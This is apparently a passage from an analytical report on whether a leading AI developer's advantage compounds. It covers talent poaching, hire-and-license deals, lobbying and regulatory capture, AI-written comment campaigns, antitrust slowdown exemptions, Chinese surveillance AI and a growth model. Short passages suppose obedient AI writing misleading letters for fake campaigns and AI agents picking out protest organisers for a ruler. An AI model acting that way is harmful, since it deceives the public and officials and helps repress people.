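A leader can widen its lead by hiring, especially if it hires from its rivals. Suppose the leader has 1,000 researchers and its rival has 500. If the leader hires 100 people from outside AI, its advantage rises from 2 to 1 to 2.2 to 1. If it hires them from the rival, the advantage rises to 2.75 to 1, unless the rival can find replacements. Small organisations have the most to lose. If a government agency with 20 technical experts lost ten of them to the leader, the leader would barely benefit, but the agency would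 lose half its expertise.

### Why a few researchers cost so much

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) puts annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher, around $1 million for most researchers at frontier developers, and over $30 million for the stars. A small difference in ability can produce a pay gap this large when one person's work reaches a huge market and several slightly weaker people can't replace it. In Epoch AI's example, a developer has enough compute for ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, while a very good researcher learns from two. Hiring additional very good researchers adds little, because they learn from the same two.

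A star is also worth more to a larger employer. A method that saves 2% of compute is worth $800 million a year to a company that spends $40 billion on compute, but only $20 million to one that spends $1 billion. The larger company can therefore outbid the smaller one for the same person, so a lead in compute could become a lead in talent.

Junior pay differs too. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power. Epoch AI guesses that this pay gap partly explains why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

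### Meta's recruitment drive

In 2025, Meta was well behind the leaders in AI and spent heavily to catch up. In June, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. By the end of the month, Meta had named 11 researchers it had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Fortune (2025). Wired reported pay packages of up to $300 million over four years, although a Meta spokesperson called such reports false, as *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* notes.

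Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, lost much of its founding team. Murati reportedly turned down about $1 billion from Meta for the company. Meta then hired five of its founding members one at a time, and three others returned to OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). One of the five, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly received a package worth $1.5 billion over six years.

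Meta found it harder to keep people. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Tulloch, who joined in October 2025, was leaving by September 2026. Several other recruits left quickly, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, left after the company asked him to report to Wang. He raised $1 billion for a new firm and drew nearly all its founding team from Meta's research organisation.

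The new laboratory's first model, released in April 2026, did worse on most benchmarks than open-weight models from around the same time. But by September, Muse Spark 1.3 was behind only two Anthropic models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*. The recruits were not the only cause of this improvement. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to write training tasks, and projected that Meta would have more AI compute than OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year.

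Meta could afford this because it earned $201 billion in revenue in 2025, mostly from advertising. The competition for staff therefore helped a rich challenger catch up but weakened a start-up that might have become another challenger.

### Does the leader keep attracting people?

Google DeepMind's experience suggests a lead in talent can fade. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind made 49% of these companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% in 2025–26. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

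Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in 2023 to 2 in the third quarter of 2026. These ratios partly reflect growth. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, and DeepMind's by 27%. If both lost 10% of their staff each year, those growth rates alone would give Anthropic a ratio of 16 and DeepMind a ratio of 3.7.

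Retention figures show a smaller difference. Fortune (2025) cites a study by the investment firm SignalFire in which Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. But the same study found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

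Anthropic attracted these people while it had much less compute than OpenAI, so having more compute was not decisive. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that one attraction was stock in companies that had not yet gone public. Now that investors value Anthropic at over a trillion dollars, new recruits can no longer expect the same gains, and early employees will be better able to afford to leave.

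### Hiring the team without buying the company

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is one of several in which a large company hired a start-up's key people and licensed its technology without acquiring the rest of the company. Critics call this a "reverse acqui-hire" and suspect buyers use it to avoid merger review. The first four deals below come from a letter that three US senators sent to the competition authorities (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). The number of people who left Inflection comes from American Action Forum, and the Poolside deal comes from The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

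| Date | Buyer and start-up | Reported price | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft, Inflection | $650 million | Founders and 70 employees |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | $14.3 billion, including a 49% stake | Chief executive and other leading staff |
| July 2025 | Google, Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Two co-founders and research staff |
| December 2025 | Nvidia, Groq | $17 billion to $20 billion | Founder, president and other staff |
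| By September 2026 | Nvidia, Poolside | $6 billion | 109 employees |

These deals can weaken companies other than the start-up. Google, Scale AI's largest customer, cut ties once Meta owned nearly half the company. Scale AI soon dismissed 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. Meta gained Scale AI's leaders but not control of the supply of training data, because Google and other developers had alternatives. Kan and colleagues report that three of Scale AI's competitors now each have annualised revenue above $1 billion, and that several firms barely a year old have reached about $100 million.

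Groq may be harder to replace because it designed chips that competed with Nvidia's. It is raising $650 million to rebuild without its founder and senior engineers. The Justice Department is investigating the deal and could seek fines, though according to The Next Web, Nvidia is unlikely to have to unwind it. Even a successful case might not restore Groq as the competitor it was, because a court could not make the engineers return.

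### Universities and public agencies

Companies also recruit people who would otherwise teach, publish openly or advise governments. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of AI scientists who work in industry and publish research earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. As the gap grew, more researchers joined large, established firms. Those who moved to industry published less and patented more.

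*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Open publication therefore helps firms find the people they want, who then publish less. The economists estimate that, because of these moves, about 1,000 fewer AI papers are published each year, and 2,000 fewer in the rest of computer science. Rivals who rely on published research would then catch up more slowly.

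Universities can't easily compete on compute either, and by 2024 industry was producing 90% of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is weak evidence of a recent change. The recruitment company Second Talent reports that new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that academic jobs absorbed the increase.

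Governments face a similar pay gap. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 (roughly $190,000), and the standard US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about 80% more than either maximum. Some people accept lower pay because they value the work, and the UK institute recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from DeepMind. But an agency that relies on such people can lose a whole area of expertise when one or two leave.

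### What people take with them

People who leave also spread knowledge. They know which expensive experiments failed, so their new employer needn't repeat them. Tencent gained some of this knowledge when it made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist, as Tom's Hardware reported.

California makes such moves easier because its courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a rival. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology industry around Boston. In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers about 40% more often than the sample average. They found no similar difference in other Californian industries under the same law, so the law can't be the whole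 explanation.

Michigan provides better evidence that the law matters. The state began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then became less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in states that still did not enforce the clauses. The effect was stronger for inventors who specialized in narrow technical fields, as many AI researchers do.

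DeepMind, based in London, enforces non-competes of six to twelve months on full pay, according to The Next Web. If the frontier moves two points a month on Epoch AI's index, it will have moved 12 to 24 points before someone who leaves can join a competitor. Companies in California can't rely on non-competes, so they have to use other methods. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Companies can also use trade secret law. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, alleging that OpenAI extracted confidential information from job candidates.

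Secrecy can drive people away. DeepMind tightened its publication rules and delayed some papers by six months to keep rivals from benefiting. Its recruitment worsened over the same period, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the company less attractive to scientists who wanted to publish.

Some people who leave AI companies start competitors, as former OpenAI staff did when they founded Anthropic in 2021. More recently, David Silver left DeepMind and raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, and Jeff Dean and three colleagues left Google to start Discovery Loop. But starting a competitor has become much more expensive. Silver's $1.1 billion would cover about ten days of Anthropic's current spending on compute and infrastructure.

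Mobility does not always favour the follower, either. If eight engineers join Anthropic from OpenAI for every one who goes the other way, Anthropic probably learns more than it reveals. Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas can make up for having a tenth of the compute. A company that learns a new method immediately may still need three months to train a model with it, and more time to find out which details matter.

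### When AI does more of the research

If AI can do most research, a company with few experts but many chips could compete more easily. Some researchers already worry that their bargaining power will decline, according to Axios. Epoch AI expects top researchers to gain bargaining power for now, because a person with good judgement can direct a growing number of AI agents. Their pay should fall once AI also chooses experiments better than they do.

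But before that happens, AI may make the leader a more attractive employer. Earlier calculations suggested that a model eight points better could double research effort. A researcher who left a company with such a model for a rival might then get only half as much done, even with the same salary and number of chips. The most ambitious people would have a strong reason to stay.

The secrecy that automation allows would also limit what rivals could learn by hiring. Suppose that everyone who knows a method has a 10% chance of joining a rival within a year, independently of the others. If 50 people know it, at least one will almost certainly do so. If only five people know it, the chance is 41%. A rival with plenty of compute might need fewer experts than before, but it would find it harder to hire someone who knows what the leader has discovered.

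### What to measure

An analyst should count moves by senior staff between each pair of companies, especially people who have led training runs or designed important methods, and adjust the counts for each company's size and growth. The figures suggest compounding only if a developer's share of these people rises by more each year, and even then the cause might be a temporary attraction, such as an approaching share sale. Epoch AI keeps databases of company staff and a daily archive of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI, which can help show which roles each company is expanding.

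Retention is most informative after bonuses and share awards have paid out, since people may stay only to collect them. Start-ups are a useful sign that talent is spreading if, after two or three years, they still have their founders and enough compute to train competitive models. A count of launches alone would include start-ups that later lost most of their staff to a larger company through a hire-and-license deal.

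For governments, the important figures are how many technical posts are unfilled, how long they take to fill, and how many candidates decline because of pay. An agency with eight of its 20 technical posts vacant may be unable to use its budget for model testing. If the same posts stay empty while developers keep hiring, the agency is losing the ability to check the leader's claims, even if its legal powers haven't changed.

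## Testing influence over rules: does the lead buy laws that protect it?

An agency that can't fill its technical posts still needs technical advice, and the best-informed source is often the company it regulates. A leading developer can therefore use its revenue and expertise to shape rules that protect that revenue, which can then fund more influence.

Unlike spending on compute, spending on influence rarely brings proportional gains. Most bills fail, but a favourable one that passes can change the terms of competition for decades. The earlier example of diffusion showed that a lead can start to compound just because rivals catch up more slowly, and a law against open-weight models or distillation could slow them down.

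### What counts as capture

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established firms support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture more broadly, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition includes rules that are too weak but excludes cases in which a company persuades officials to do something that benefits the public.

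Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The majority feared weak rules, or none, more than strict ones.

Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it mattered. One said that developers had little to protect because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. A company with Anthropic's revenue now has plenty to protect. The other said that regulatory barriers add little when a training run already costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about newcomers that train their own frontier models, but many challengers avoid most of that cost by building on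 open-weight models, and a rule could still keep them out.

### How a lead becomes influence

Lobbying is the most visible channel, and experts named advocacy as important in 13 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both spent record amounts on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic spent $1.6 million, about 12 minutes of its current revenue. The leader's nearest rival can easily afford to lobby just as hard, so the companies' financial advantage is over start-ups, unions and charities rather than each other.

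Election spending involves much larger sums. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Donald Trump before the 2024 election. AI companies and investors now also fund political committees on opposing sides. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Some of this spending cancels out, but candidates may still learn to avoid talking about AI regulation.

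Companies can also influence policy by supplying expertise that officials lack. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. A company might hold a workshop on the risks of AI and steer officials towards the risks it already manages well. It can also withhold information, or move a political argument into technical details that only its engineers understand. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their ignorance seek help from companies with a stake in the answer.

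Officials can reduce this dependence by examining the models directly. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US Commerce Department's AI centre evaluate their models before release. Early access gives officials their own evidence, but they still need staff who can interpret it.

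Compliance costs can protect large companies even when a rule applies equally to everyone. Suppose certifying a model costs $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a US-led international body that would certify companies and countries, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for such a process, while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle with it. Exempting small companies would remove much of this problem. Even without an exemption, certification would do little to protect OpenAI from Google.

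Government contracts give officials a reason to protect a supplier. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre in Memphis, as Bode reported on Techdirt. The civil rights and environmental groups suing allege that xAI did not get the necessary permits. The department argued that stopping the turbines would threaten national security because xAI's technology supports military operations. But a government can also act against a developer. That same month, the same government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

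People who move between government and industry bring contacts as well as knowledge. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had been known as a critic of the technology industry, later joined the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the European Union's AI Act. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much such moves mattered in 2024, but several expected more of them once AI laws were in force. One said that the people who write the first rules will be in great demand, because a company's survival may depend on how an agency interprets a single line.

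### The fight over state laws

Developers' efforts to override state AI laws are a useful test of what this influence can achieve. Federal pre-emption would mean that a national law replaces the states' rules or prevents states from making their own. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reports that companies have asked for one federal transparency standard instead of several state ones.

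The first major attempt to block state AI regulation failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on it from a budget bill. K-12 Dive reported that opponents had argued the moratorium would endanger children online. The White House tried again in March 2026 with a four-page list of priorities for a national law, which exposed a split among Republicans, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). By June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were preparing a bipartisan bill, which Semafor expected to adopt some standards from existing state laws.

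Even with record lobbying and a sympathetic president, the industry could not quickly get what it wanted. Voters' concern about AI, especially its effects on children, made a blanket moratorium hard to defend. But the industry can lose some votes and still face no comprehensive federal law, as long as Congress passes nothing. It can also try again next year with more money.

### What obedient AI makes cheaper

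Suppose a company wants to follow 1,000 state bills, and a lawyer needs three hours to read each one and draft an amendment. That would take one lawyer about a year and a half of full-time work, and much of it would have to be repeated whenever the bills changed. An AI system could do most of it overnight. It could also monitor every agency proceeding, write to each legislator about jobs in their district, and produce a different letter for every supporter.

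Obedience removes another limit, because an obedient AI won't expose a fake campaign or refuse to write a misleading letter, whereas a lobbyist or junior employee might.

More letters may not bring much more influence, though. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final federal rules. It also cites a survey in which 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Companies may therefore have more influence if they use AI to write a few detailed technical submissions than to send thousands of emails.

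Tran and colleagues also examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less research and law than universities, civil society groups and government bodies did. This counts against the idea that companies control regulators through public comments alone, but the study didn't measure whose advice officials followed. AI could help businesses catch up in citations, but it could equally help a small charity write a submission it couldn't have afforded before.

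AI can't so easily increase the time officials have to read. In Ireland, the Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information stopped accepting appeals by email after receiving long AI-written submissions, some inaccurate or irrelevant. People must now appeal through its website or by post. One official wrote that staff risked missing the point of the long appeals, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). If officials stop trusting written comments, they may rely more on people they already know. AI would then make private meetings more valuable, which would help companies that can already get them.

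### The Southern California campaign

The best-documented AI-assisted campaign concerned gas appliances. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, voted on rules to favour electric heaters over gas ones. Manufacturers, distributors and installers would have paid fees starting at $100 for each gas furnace and $50 for each gas water heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

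Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, while agenda items usually attract a handful. The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board rejected the rules seven to five, according to a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

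The evidence does not fully support that headline. The district never established that AI wrote the comments, and CiviClick did not explain how the campaign used its AI tools. The company's chief executive said the campaign had contacted more than half a million people, so many of the comments may have come from residents who agreed to send them.

Staff contacted about 175 of the apparent senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Only five replied, and three of them said they had not written the comments. Those replies are enough to show that something went wrong, but too few to estimate how often. Even if the five were a random sample, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

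It is also uncertain whether the campaign changed the result of the vote. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two members changing sides would have reversed the result. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and many residents at the meeting were worried about costs. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported before the vote that a coalition including the country's largest gas utility had already weakened and delayed the proposal.

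A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group used another platform, Speak4, to oppose air pollution rules. The *San Francisco Chronicle* confirmed that at least ten emails went out in people's names without their consent, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the oil company Chevron had given the group $150,000 and that regulators recommended delaying the rules.

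California responded with SB 1159, which became law in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The law clarifies that an AI system is not a "person" for purposes of public participation. A California State Assembly analysis notes the objection that the bill creates barriers to participation without dealing with fraud. An email sent in a real resident's name will still look genuine unless somebody contacts the resident.

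Neither campaign worked for an AI developer, so neither is an example of an AI leader protecting its lead. They show that anyone with a modest budget can buy these methods. A leading developer would have an advantage only if its models were much more persuasive or it could run far more of them.

### Telling capture from honest agreement

A rule that matches a company's request may still be a good rule, and Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match alone does not establish capture. Comparing successive drafts with what officials and independent experts wanted before the company became involved is more informative. According to Birhane and colleagues, officials drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry participation, and each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. An analyst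 could ask who requested each change and what reasons they gave.

News reports can help identify the tactics to look for. Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape public debate or to evade existing laws. Their study does not measure how much capture occurs, and the tactics that journalists often report may not be the most effective.

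Another test is who pays to comply. If a rule costs the company that requested it more than it costs rivals, self-protection is an unlikely motive. If the company already does everything the rule requires, it pays nothing extra, while competitors may have to spend more. A former congressional staffer described this motive to Wei and colleagues.

Companies often split over a rule according to who would gain from it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, while start-ups and researchers defended them. Both companies sell access to closed models, so they would gain from restrictions on open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among the critics who saw a risk of regulatory capture. But the warning could also be right, because a developer can't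 recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Only evidence about what the models can do would settle whether restrictions are justified.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. This is a reason not to assume that every call for regulation is an attempt to protect a lead. But the paper also notes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage.

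### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Supporters of the White House AI accord can argue that companies can start voluntary checks at once, while Congress might take years to pass a law. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the accord as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Critics see it as a way to avoid regulation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Chen (2026) warns in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that large developers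 could use their role in safety policy to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The fear of monopoly has little support so far, because the accord adds no costs for companies that did not sign. Wheeler's criticism is stronger, because Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that self-regulation would replace law, and all six signatories benefit if the accord delays stricter rules. Much depends on whether auditors can choose what to examine and can publish bad results.

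Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord law. Binding audits would make it harder for the six companies to evade scrutiny, but if the same audits were required of a company with 30 employees, they would also become the barrier that Chen fears.

### Permission to slow down together

AI developers have also asked for protection from antitrust law so that they can agree to slow development. Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had sought a narrower one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

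The case for an exemption is that each company may want to slow down but fear losing its position if it does so alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Just Security explains that federal agencies have withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that a ruling on a specific plan often takes months. Companies already face legal risk, since a lawsuit in September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of already making an illegal agreement to slow down (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

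The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to protect their businesses. Suppose four developers each plan to spend $30 billion on a new model but agree to wait a year. Each can keep selling its existing model without fear that the others will make it obsolete. They would then have the same weak incentive to innovate that Arrow described in a secure monopolist. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions together.

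But an agreement to slow down would do little to protect the four developers' lead if it left outsiders free to continue. If the four are eight index points ahead and slow from two points a month to one, an outsider that keeps gaining two points a month will catch up in eight months. The four would keep their lead only if outsiders also had to slow down or couldn't get the chips to continue. A request to restrict outsiders would therefore be much better evidence than the slowdown itself that the four are trying to protect their lead, although a slowdown for safety would also fail if a reckless outsider could overtake everyone.

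Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Agencies could approve a specific plan in a letter and withdraw their approval if the companies misused it, whereas Congress would have to pass another law to remove an exemption. To make misuse harder, the agencies could approve only limits on named dangerous capabilities, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and set an expiry date. Companies that mainly want to slow down for safety should find those conditions easy to accept.

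## Testing state loops: control at home and growth against other countries

A government can change the rules itself, whereas a company has to persuade a government to change them. A government also has police, taxes and borders. When a state operates the AI, its lead can grow in two ways. AI can help rulers keep control at home, and the money they spend on it can improve the technology. AI can also make the country's economy grow faster than others, and the extra output can fund more AI. The government's rivals are domestic opponents in the first contest and foreign states in the second, so it could win one and lose the other.

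### Does surveillance pay for better surveillance?

The most detailed evidence on control at home comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether unrest leads local police to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest and help the sellers innovate.

The economists found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in a global database of news reports covering 2014 to 2020. They searched nearly three million government procurement contracts for purchases from 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software, and identified 28,023 contracts with police and other public security agencies. To measure innovation, they counted the new software and major upgrades that firms must register with a ministry.

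When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), public security agencies' AI purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest increased.

A booming economy could still explain this link, because it might bring a city both more protests and more money for police technology. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local output, population and government revenue, then used the weather to test whether unrest caused the purchases. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people protest, but a police budget can't affect the weather. On days when unrest broke out elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether it would also break out in a given prefecture. The economists used an algorithm to choose the best predictors from 18 weather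 measures and their combinations, then looked only at the unrest that these predicted. A one-standard-deviation rise in predicted unrest was associated with a rise in purchases of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. This points to a causal effect, provided that the weather did not affect purchases in some other way.

Police forces also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

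The effect on later unrest is harder to measure because police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused unrest. The economists instead compared how much unrest prefectures had in weather that usually brings it. Where the existing stock of police AI was one standard deviation larger, that weather had about a quarter less effect. A similar increase in AI and cameras together cut the effect by at least half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference, so the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local government.

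The evidence for this link is weaker than for the others. Two of the four main estimates are statistically significant only at the 10% level. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI was not random, so prefectures that bought more AI may also have policed protests differently in unmeasured ways. The data on unrest also come from news reports, which a government can censor. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors had generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

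The economists looked at firms whose first government contract came from a public security agency in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years, the contract had led to about 10 additional software products per firm, an increase of 49%. About half of these were for commercial customers, such as shops. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before their contracts. A contract brings revenue and can also bring data, and a firm can use what it learns from the data in its commercial products. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

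The size of the effect depends on the comparison, though. The police contractors also produced about 10 more products than firms whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with as much unrest. When the economists controlled for firm size and contract value, the difference fell to about four, and in one version it was not statistically significant. They argue that this control removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one of the ways a contract helps.

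Police contractors were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting. The study found no sign that firms without contracts lost out, but it could not show whether facial recognition drew money and talent away from other kinds of AI.

### A secure regime without a growing lead

Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can reinforce each other, but they measured each link separately and did not estimate a loop gain. Two of their results together count against compounding. If unrest leads police to buy AI and those purchases reduce unrest, police who succeed have less reason to buy more. Purchases would then decline unless the government wanted AI for other reasons.

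But a regime only needs enough of an advantage over its opponents to stop them from organising. That advantage doesn't have to grow every year, and the cameras and software the regime has already bought keep working. The Chinese evidence is therefore stronger support for the idea that AI can entrench a government than for the idea that the government's power keeps accelerating. The economists' claim about entrenchment is also modest, since they do not argue that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

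The results may not carry over to other kinds of AI. Police video is valuable to a firm that sells facial recognition to shops, but much less valuable to a developer training a model to write software. A police contract that transforms a small firm would barely affect a developer with Anthropic's revenue. Newer AI could, however, do far more for a ruler. Facial recognition can identify a protester, but officers still have to make the arrest. Obedient AI agents could read messages, pick out organisers and replace officials who might have resigned or leaked the ruler's plans. Such agents could also weaken voters' control over a democratic government.

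A government doesn't need its own AI industry to use AI this way. Beraja and colleagues cite reports that Chinese firms already export surveillance AI to other autocracies. Such a purchase may make the buyer's rule more secure, but the money improves Chinese products, so the buyer gets only the political half of the loop. A democracy can get the technological half, as the United States did when its military research funding helped to create the internet.

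### How a fixed lag becomes a growing share

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a country might come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. If two economies both grow by 3% a year and one is a year behind, the leader is always 3% larger and always produces 50.7% of their combined output. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work. Today, a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If it could build AI and robots to do the work, more output would mean more labour, which would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up.

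In the simplest version, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so an economy that doubles in size also grows twice as fast. Output then follows

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is the time since then, and *k* sets how strongly output speeds up growth. The bottom of the fraction shrinks steadily towards zero, where output would become infinite. In suitable units, output is simply 1 divided by the time left until that point.

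Suppose a follower is on the same path, one year behind. When the leader has one year left, the follower has two. Their outputs are then 1 and 0.5, so the leader produces 67% of their combined output.

| Leader's time left | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share | Time for the leader to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.1 | 0.09 | 52% | 5 years |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 6 months |
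| 0.1 year | 10 | 0.91 | 92% | 18 days |
| 0.01 year | 100 | 0.99 | 99% | 2 days |

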